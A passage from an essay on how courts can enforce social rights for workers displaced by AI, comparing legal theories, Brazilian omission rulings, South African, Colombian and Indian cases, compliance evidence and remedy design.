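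King's approach also gives judges reason to ask whether officials' decisions deserve deference. If a labour ministry had studied AI's effect on clerical work, consulted the unions and chosen to fund wage subsidies instead of retraining, a judge who would have preferred retraining should leave that decision alone. Brazil's Congress had made no comparable decision, since none of its bills on automation had come to a vote, so judges had no decision to defer to.

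If a claimant asks a court to set the pace of AI adoption, all four reasons favour restraint. Flexibility probably matters most, because a sensible limit may become pointless within months. But King's small steps are slow, and if each narrow point takes a year or more to get through the appeals, the case law will mostly concern AI systems no longer in use.

### Rulings that a legislature can answer

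The American constitutional scholar Mark Tushnet offers a different solution in *Weak Courts, Strong Rights* (2008). Under what he calls weak-form review, judges state what a right requires, but the legislature can respond with an ordinary statute, without amending the constitution. British judges, for example, can declare a statute incompatible with human rights, but it stays in force until Parliament changes it. Weak-form review suits cases about AI because judges are likely to make mistakes in them, and the legislature can easily correct those mistakes.

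However, it works only if the legislature responds. Brazil's Congress had not finished a bill, though it had never argued that workers need no protection from automation. Justice Gilmar Mendes told his colleagues that Germany's Constitutional Court sometimes leaves a flawed law in force and urges lawmakers to reform it. German scholars think such an appeal is not binding, but lawmakers usually act on it because they understand that the court will otherwise strike down the law next time. Brazil's justices cannot make that threat over automation, because there is no law to strike down.

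Rosalind Dixon, an Australian constitutional lawyer, sees the relationship between courts and legislatures as a dialogue, and argued in a 2007 article that judges are most useful against two legislative failings. Lawmakers have "blind spots" when they overlook how a rule will affect some people, and "burdens of inertia" when a reform that few of them oppose never reaches the top of the agenda. South Africa's online-only grant applications are a good example of a blind spot, and Brazil's automation bills of inertia. Dixon recommends that courts combine a demanding view of the right with a mild order, or a modest view with a strict order. The Brazilian justices took a demanding view of the duty to legislate and gave a fairly mild order.

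Katharine Young, in *Constituting Economic and Social Rights* (2012), describes courts as catalysts that reduce the political effort a reform needs. A court can begin with a mild order and issue stricter ones if the government does not respond. This is probably the most promising of the theories for AI, since judges would not need to know the right policy at the start. But they would need a stricter order to turn to, and Barroso doubted that his Court had one for automation.

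### Unsettling an institution

Charles Sabel and William Simon of Columbia Law School studied American lawsuits over schools, prisons, police forces and public housing. In *Destabilization Rights* (2004), they concluded that the successful ones rarely depended on the judge knowing how to run the institution. The claimants showed that an institution kept failing to meet basic standards and that ordinary politics was not correcting it. After the judge's finding, the institution could not go on as before, so the two sides negotiated goals, measured the results and revised the plan. Sabel and Simon also thought that disrupting one institution could improve others connected to it, so the side effects that worried Fuller may sometimes be welcome.

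This approach would work for the public bodies that displaced workers rely on, such as South Africa's social security agency, which has paid grants late. A judge could require the agency to agree on targets with the claimants' organizations, publish its results every quarter and change its methods if it missed the targets. Such an order would not go out of date when AI improved, because it would contain no assumptions about AI.

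This approach would not help with the fall in junior hiring, because there is no single institution to unsettle. Thousands of companies have each made a lawful decision not to recruit, and competition gives them reasons to keep doing so. A court could unsettle the employment ministry, which might then do more for young people, but the court would influence the companies only indirectly, through the ministry.

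### Three years for one ruling

At the 2025 hearing, Barroso explained his dislike of deadlines with figures on how long technologies took to reach 100 million users: 75 years for fixed-line telephones, 16 for mobile phones, 7 for the internet and two months for ChatGPT. In his own case, he asked Congress and the government for their views on 21 September 2022, about ten weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The ruling came just over three years later, although both sides agreed that Congress had passed no law. The deadline adds two more years. If Congress then passes a weak law and someone immediately challenges it, a case of the same length would end in late 2030.

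Mendes pointed out that legislatures can pass laws with an expiry date, but courts are supposed to settle a matter more or less for good. Mendonça doubted that even a statute could keep up. He thought any law passed within 18 months would be inadequate for the critical moments that may come over the following decades, and took this as a reason not to hurry. But a law or a court order can require the government to review it every year. South Africa's *Grootboom* ruling already requires the state to keep its programmes under review.

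How quickly a ruling goes out of date depends on which facts it relies on. A ruling that AI cannot yet handle a certain kind of insurance claim may be wrong by the time the appeal ends, but one that requires an employer to prove its reasons, or a ministry to count the people losing their jobs, should last much longer. The Hangzhou judges relied on the company's failure to show that Zhou's contract had become impossible to perform, which a better model would not by itself have changed. They did not assess how good the company's AI was at checking answers.

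### What to ask a court to do

Much therefore depends on how the claimant frames the case:

| What the court has to decide | What the judge needs to find out | How well courts do it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether AI really took a dismissed worker's job | One employer's records and witnesses | Well |
| Whether an employer consulted staff in time | Dates and documents | Well, often within months |
| Whether a government has a plan and reasons for it | What officials considered and published | Well |
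| Whether a scheme leaves out people in need | Who qualifies and who does not | Well, if including them costs little |
| Whether a benefit is high enough | The government's calculation | Fairly well at finding errors, badly at choosing a figure |
| How fast employers may adopt AI | Forecasts for the whole economy, and how competitors and customers would react | Badly |

Reasonableness review can be demanding even when the judge knows little about the subject. In the nevirapine case, South African judges who were not pharmacologists could see that the government's safety concerns did not explain why doctors outside the pilot sites had to withhold the drug.

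Setting the speed of AI adoption is different because a judge has no way to check whether a given speed is right. Economists disagree about whether AI will eliminate jobs on a large scale, and no treaty or constitution contains a standard for choosing between a slower transition and cheaper services. Parliament does not know the right speed either, but it can negotiate a compromise and change it after an election.

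Courts still affect how fast employers automate, even when they do only what they do well. The Hangzhou ruling roughly doubled the cost of replacing someone like Zhou, which may lead some employers to automate later and others to hire less. The judges had no reason to weigh those effects, and neither party had much reason to raise them. If China's legislators dislike the effects, they can amend the severance rules, which is far easier than undoing a constitutional ruling on how many people a bank must employ.

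## Remedies, and whether they are obeyed

After finding a breach, a court can declare that the government broke the law and leave the rest to ministers, set the legislature a deadline, write temporary rules, award something to a named person, or supervise a reform for years. Governments have obeyed some of these orders far more often than others. Speed also matters for workers replaced by AI, because an order that takes ten years to carry out will mostly help other people.

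### What happened to the Grootboom community

The order in *Grootboom* was a declaration that the state had to "devise, fund, implement and supervise" relief for people in desperate need. The judges set no deadline and asked nobody to report back to the court. The South African Human Rights Commission agreed to monitor progress, according to ESCR-Net's *Government of the Republic of South Africa & Ors v Grootboom*.

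New Frame's *Irene Grootboom's unbuilt house* (2020) reports that the residents settled their own claim for temporary shelter with the government while the Constitutional Court was still hearing argument. They received building materials, a piece of land and basic services. The municipality then argued that the judgment required it to help the most desperate first, and that people with a shack and a tap were no longer the most desperate. The residents' lawyer, Geoff Budlender, called this "deeply ironic" but admitted the argument had some truth in it. The residents went back on the waiting list, and most had state housing by 2011, three years after Grootboom died.

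Other people gained more from the ruling. The government created an emergency housing programme in 2004, and most municipalities set aside money for it, called a "Grootboom allocation". But the head of the legal group that litigates many of these cases told New Frame that the state has refused to implement its own programmes. Justice Yacoob said he had written the judgment assuming that South Africa had a "bona fide government". After Grootboom's death, Ismail Jamie, one of her lawyers, told the Mail & Guardian that he regretted not following up the ruling.

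Follow-up by the litigants probably explains much of the difference between this case and the nevirapine case two years later. The court did not supervise that order either, but the Treatment Action Campaign had a mass membership and kept up the pressure. When the province of Mpumalanga was slow to supply the drug, the campaign began contempt proceedings. A union that wins a declaration that the national employment strategy ignores AI should expect to do the same.

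### Two deadlines for Brazil's Congress

In December 2023 Brazil's Supreme Federal Court ruled in ADO 20 that Congress had breached the constitution by never regulating paternity leave. Fathers had been getting the five days that the 1988 constitution set as a stopgap. The Court gave Congress 18 months to legislate and said it would set the rule itself if Congress did not, according to IBDP (2026), a Brazilian institute for social security law.

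Congress missed the mid-2025 deadline by less than a year. The president signed the law, which began as a Senate bill in 2007, on 31 March 2026 (Senado Federal, *Projeto de Lei n° 5811, de 2025*, 2025). Paternity leave will rise to 10 days in 2027, 15 in 2028 and 20 in 2029, the last step only if the government meets its fiscal targets (Linero, Nasciutti and colleagues, *Governo sanciona lei que amplia licença-paternidade para 20 dias e cria salário-paternidade*, 2026). So the ruling has produced a law, but a father whose child was born in 2026 still got five days.

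The second case, ADO 74, concerned extra pay for arduous work. In Supremo Tribunal Federal's *Ação Direta de Inconstitucionalidade por Omissão 74* (2024), the justices again allowed Congress 18 months. This time they attached no consequence for missing the date, and they described the period as a reasonable guide, not an imposed deadline. It ended around December 2025. Two weeks after the ruling, a senator recommended that his committee approve a bill on the subject. The committee took the bill off its agenda in September 2024 and again in July 2025, when it asked for a public hearing. Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 3694, de 2019* (2019) lists no later step and describes the bill as awaiting the hearing.

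Both rights come from Article 7 of the constitution, and both had gone without a statute since 1988. The obvious difference between the orders is that only the first contained a threat. Another possible explanation for the different outcomes is that paternity pay is popular and comes out of social security, while employers would have to pay the supplement for arduous work. The automation ruling, with its 24-month deadline, resembles ADO 74 on both counts.

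### Do deadlines need a threat?

Cambuhy Júnior (2025), in *Ação Direta de Inconstitucionalidade por Omissão*, a master's dissertation, followed up every ruling of this type in which the Court had found an omission. By November 2024 he could judge the result in nine of them. The responsible legislature had done what the Court required in five and had not in four. Sorting his nine cases by the kind of order gives this picture:

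| What the Court ordered | Rulings | Obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of the omission and nothing more | 3 | 2 |
| A deadline with no consequence | 2 | 0 |
| An interim rule, or a consequence for missing the deadline | 4 | 3 |

The two bare notices that worked concerned civil servants' pay and careers, and Cambuhy Júnior thinks they worked because those groups could mobilize. The consequences in the last row varied. In one case, the existing law on sharing revenue with local governments would have lapsed. In another, the federal audit court would have set the terms of the compensation that the federal government owed to exporting states, and the two sides settled.

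Nine cases are too few to prove much, and the Court may attach consequences mainly where Congress is willing to act anyway. But ADO 20 and ADO 74, which came too late for his count, seem to fit the same pattern. If a late law counts as obedience, and if Congress has still passed nothing on arduous work, Congress has now obeyed four of the five orders that carried a consequence and none of the three that only set a deadline.

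The constitution's drafting history supports opponents of such threats. Rodrigues and Barros (2025), in *A ação direta de inconstitucionalidade por omissão e a evolução da jurisprudência*, show that the drafters considered letting the Court fill a gap itself if the legislature missed a deadline. An earlier proposal by the deputy Michel Temer would have had the Court send Congress a bill. The final text includes neither idea and allows the Court only to notify the legislature. The justices have developed the stronger orders through case law since 2007.

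Some members of Congress have responded by trying to restrict omission cases. Bill 4609/2020 would bar them on any subject that had been before Congress in the previous five years, and a committee of the Chamber of Deputies has approved a version of it. Cambuhy Júnior thinks the bill would make these cases almost impossible, since Congress nearly always has a bill pending on any given subject. The bill would probably have blocked the automation case.

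### When the court writes the rules

A court can supply a missing rule itself when the legislature does not act, as Brazil's Supreme Federal Court did for strikes by public servants. At first it had only told Congress that the law was missing, and Congress had done nothing. In October 2007, in cases brought by unions for police officers in Espírito Santo, education workers in the city of João Pessoa and court staff in Pará, the court applied the private-sector strike law to all public servants.

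Public servants could strike immediately. But 18 years after the 2007 ruling, Congress had still not passed a law on such strikes, and the Court had gone on making the rules. In 2016 it decided that public employers should normally dock strikers' pay. In 2017 it banned all police strikes, including those by the officers whose union had helped to win the 2007 ruling.

An interim rule that everyone can tolerate removes the pressure to legislate. The same thing happened after 2019, when the Court extended the law against racism to cover homophobia. Congress has never legislated, so Cambuhy Júnior counts that ruling as disobeyed, even though the protection exists. Five-day paternity leave was also an interim rule, written by the Constitution's drafters, and it lasted 37 years.

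Legislatures may be more likely to act while a court's coming rule is uncertain than after the court has set it. Article 7 also guarantees notice of dismissal in proportion to length of service, and this right too lacked a statute. In June 2011 the Court heard claims from workers dismissed by the mining company Vale. The justices agreed to set a rule themselves and adjourned to decide what it should be. That October, Congress passed a statute giving 30 days' notice plus three days for each year of service, up to 90 days in total. Employers probably preferred a modest law to whatever the Court might choose.

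### Awards to named people

An order to give one person one thing is the easiest to check, but a public body can still ignore it. GroundUp's *Constitutional Court refuses damages to Ekurhuleni shack dwellers* describes how about 130 residents of a settlement near Johannesburg won an order for housing, which the municipality did not carry out. They went back to court for 15 million rand in damages, or about 115,000 rand each. The Constitutional Court narrowly rejected their claim, and the majority held that damages could not be used to enforce socioeconomic rights.

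A 2024 order of the Constitutional Court of South Africa is better designed. It gave Cape Town six months to find a named group of tenants emergency housing in or near their own part of the city, and barred their eviction until the city did so. Delay therefore hurts the property owner more than the tenants, which gives the owner a strong reason to press the city to comply.

Awards against private employers raise fewer of these problems. If Zhou's company in Hangzhou had refused to pay him, a court could have seized the money from its accounts without needing a minister or parliament to agree. The main risk is that the employer is insolvent, which was a real danger for the designer in Rome.

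In Colombia, an official or manager who disobeys a tutela order can be fined or jailed, so people use the procedure heavily. In 2008 Colombians filed about 143,000 tutelas over health care, many for treatment their insurer already owed them. Each ruling helped one patient but left the insurer free to refuse the next, so the Constitutional Court tried a broader remedy.

### Supervised orders in Colombia and India

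In ruling T-760 (2008), the Constitutional Court of Colombia took 22 ordinary health claims and ordered the government to repair the system that had produced them. Formal employees and their families had one package of treatments, and poorer people had a much smaller one. The Court ordered the government to merge the two, and by 2012 it had done so. As a result, people who lose a formal job no longer lose half their medical cover with it. Health claims fell for two years but then rose again, to more than 200,000 in 2018, and in 2025 the Court was still issuing orders about underfunding.

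T-025 (2004) dealt with people driven from their homes by Colombia's armed conflict. The Court joined 108 claims from about 1,150 families and declared an "unconstitutional state of affairs", meaning a failure so widespread that no single official could fix it. The government had a policy for displaced people but had never funded it adequately. The judges ordered the government to match the budget to the policy, then kept the case open, holding public hearings and demanding figures.

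The budget grew several times over, and most displaced children got into school. But surveys some years later still found more than nine in ten displaced families living in poverty. César Rodríguez-Garavito, a Colombian legal scholar, compares this case with a 1998 ruling in which the same court ordered improvements to overcrowded prisons but did not supervise them, and little changed. The comparison is persuasive about budgets and services, where the government could act by itself, but it shows much less about incomes, which depended on jobs being available.

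India's right-to-food case began in 2001, when the People's Union for Civil Liberties sued because people were going hungry during a drought while state granaries held tens of millions of tonnes of grain. In November that year the Supreme Court turned eight existing government schemes into legal entitlements. Every state had six months to start serving daily cooked lunches of at least 300 calories in government primary schools. The Court also appointed commissioners to report on what the states did.

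Most states missed the deadline, but nearly all were serving the lunches within a few years, and the scheme eventually fed about 120 million children. The economists Rajshri Jayaraman and Dora Simroth compared states that started at different times and found that the lunches substantially increased enrolment. This is some of the best evidence that a social-rights order changed people's lives. The campaign that formed around the case also helped win the 2005 law guaranteeing rural households 100 days of paid work a year. The Court closed the case in 2017, after Parliament passed a food security act.

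The government had already designed food schemes but was neglecting them, so the judges in Delhi did not have to design a food policy. A court could treat retraining the same way. If a ministry advertises courses and job placement for displaced workers but offers them to only a few, judges could order it to offer them to everyone who meets its own conditions.

### What the wider evidence shows

Famous cases may be unusual. Chilton and Versteeg (2017), in *Rights without Resources*, compared 196 countries and found that adopting a constitutional right to education or health care was not followed by any meaningful rise in government spending on it. According to their summary of the study, 81 per cent of constitutions contained a right to education by 2012, and 71 per cent protected access to health care.

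Rosevear (2017), in *Realizing Social Rights*, reached a partly different result for 195 countries between 2000 and 2015. He found moderately strong evidence that a right to health increases public health spending, but mixed evidence that it improves health. He found no link between a right to social security and income inequality, which is the more worrying result for people who lose their wages to AI.

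These studies measure what constitutions promise, and they average countries where courts enforce the promise with countries where nobody can sue, so they cannot show whether supervised orders work. They are good evidence against expecting much from a new clause alone, such as a constitutional right to protection from AI. Chilton and Versteeg (2025), in *The Problem of Constitutional Rights Inflation*, go further and argue that adding rights gives governments excuses to ignore the ones they dislike. In a 2020 book, they found that rights exercised through organizations, such as the right to form a union, tend to be better protected than rights people exercise alone, because an organization can defend them.

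*Social Rights Judgments and the Politics of Compliance* (2017), edited by Malcolm Langford, César Rodríguez-Garavito and Julieta Rossi, is the main collection on whether social rights rulings are obeyed. Partial compliance is common in its case studies, which cover countries including Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, India and South Africa, and results differ widely even within one country. Compliance depends on a court order's wording, its cost, who opposes it and whether the claimants stay organized. Because the contributors mostly studied well-known rulings, the book cannot give a reliable rate of compliance.

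Even organized litigants may not see a ruling carried out. Residents of Slovo Park in Johannesburg had an elected forum and experienced lawyers when they won a ruling on upgrading their settlement in 2016, but they were still waiting ten years later, according to GroundUp's *Slovo Park*.

### Who gains from these cases?

David Landau argued in *The Reality of Social Rights Enforcement* (2012) that the usual remedies mostly help the middle class, because individual awards go to people who know how to sue and orders blocking cuts protect people who already have a pension or a public salary. He thought structural orders had the best chance of reaching the poor. Similarly, Octavio Ferraz found in *Harming the Poor Through Social Rights Litigation* (2011) that Brazilian lawsuits for medicines came disproportionately from the richer states, and concluded that they diverted money from public health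 programmes that poorer people relied on. More generally, according to an openDemocracy article, a new right brings no new money, so governments are likely to shift existing funds towards whoever is likelier to claim the right.

Two replies weaken the argument but do not refute it. João Biehl and colleagues found that the claimants in 1,262 lawsuits for medicines in the southern state of Rio Grande do Sul were mostly poor, older people who depended on public health care. Daniel Brinks and Varun Gauri pointed out that counting claimants misses everyone else who benefits from a ruling. When they included these people, social-rights litigation strongly favoured the poor in India and South Africa, though less so elsewhere. The lunches in Indian schools, for example, reached millions of children whose parents had never heard of the case.

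Landau's argument fits AI rather well. An accountant with a contract, severance rights and a union can use almost every remedy described so far, while a school leaver who cannot get hired can use hardly any. If judges do nothing but increase redundancy pay, they will help the accountant but may make employers slower to hire the school leaver.

### Choosing the remedy

When the problem is a missing law, the claimant should ask for a deadline and a simple rule that takes effect if the legislature misses it. The rule should be slightly uncomfortable for the people who can get a statute passed. In the Brazilian automation case, Barroso doubted that the Court could write such a rule, but it could adapt the 2011 notice statute. For example, until Congress legislates, an employer who replaces someone with software could have to give double notice. A clerk with ten years' service would then get 120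 days instead of 60. For 200 such clerks earning 4,000 reais a month, the extra notice would cost a bank 1.6 million reais. That would not stop the bank from replacing them, but it would give its lobbyists a reason to want a proper law. The unions and parties that can bring these cases should have the request ready before the deadline passes in October 2027.

When an existing scheme wrongly excludes a group, the court can usually extend it to them immediately, as in *Khosa*. Brazil's Supreme Federal Court did this for deaf people, who had been left out of a tax exemption on cars for disabled people. It also gave Congress 18 months to legislate, and Congress wrote the change into law in 2021. This works when the group is small. Adding every uninsured worker to an unemployment scheme overnight could be enormously expensive, so claimants would do better to ask for a deadline, with the lowest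 existing benefit payable to the whole group if the government missed it.

A worker challenging a single dismissal should seek compensation from the employer, because reinstatement is of little use if the employer has abolished the post, and a structural order makes no sense for one person.

In a mass layoff, the timing of a remedy matters more than its amount. In 2009 the aircraft maker Embraer dismissed more than 4,000 workers in Brazil. Their case led to the 2022 ruling on involving unions, but the ruling came 13 years after the dismissals and covers only later layoffs. A union should therefore ask for an urgent order suspending the dismissals, or the software, until the employer has consulted. French judges have shown that this can work within months. The employer can end the suspension by holding the talks, so nobody has to supervise the order.

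### Making an order survive politics

A government that dislikes a ruling will usually appeal. In South Africa an appeal normally suspends the order, which is why the 2025 ruling on the grant for unemployed adults has not yet raised anybody's payment. Claimants can ask for enforcement in the meantime. In 2002 the Treatment Action Campaign obtained an order that the government start supplying nevirapine while it appealed, and the Constitutional Court refused to let the government challenge that interim order. The case for immediate enforcement was strong because babies would have been infected with HIV during the wait. It would be weaker for a benefit increase costing billions, but quite good for a cheap measure such as letting people apply in person.

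If the government loses the appeal, it may comply only on paper. Claimants should ask for figures that are hard to fake, reported to the court on fixed dates: how many displaced workers applied for retraining, how many got a place, and how many found a job within a year. An independent monitor helps, as India's commissioners did. A public body's promise to monitor compliance, like the one in *Grootboom*, is a poor substitute unless the judges read its reports.

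The request should also be for something the government can afford. If lawyers ask for a scheme the ministry has already designed, or a benefit it has already costed, the government has fewer excuses for not complying than if they ask for a new welfare state. This means the poorest claimants in the poorest countries will get the most modest orders. The union also has to budget for the years after the judgment, including the cost of going back to court, because ministers know when its lawyers have moved on to another case.
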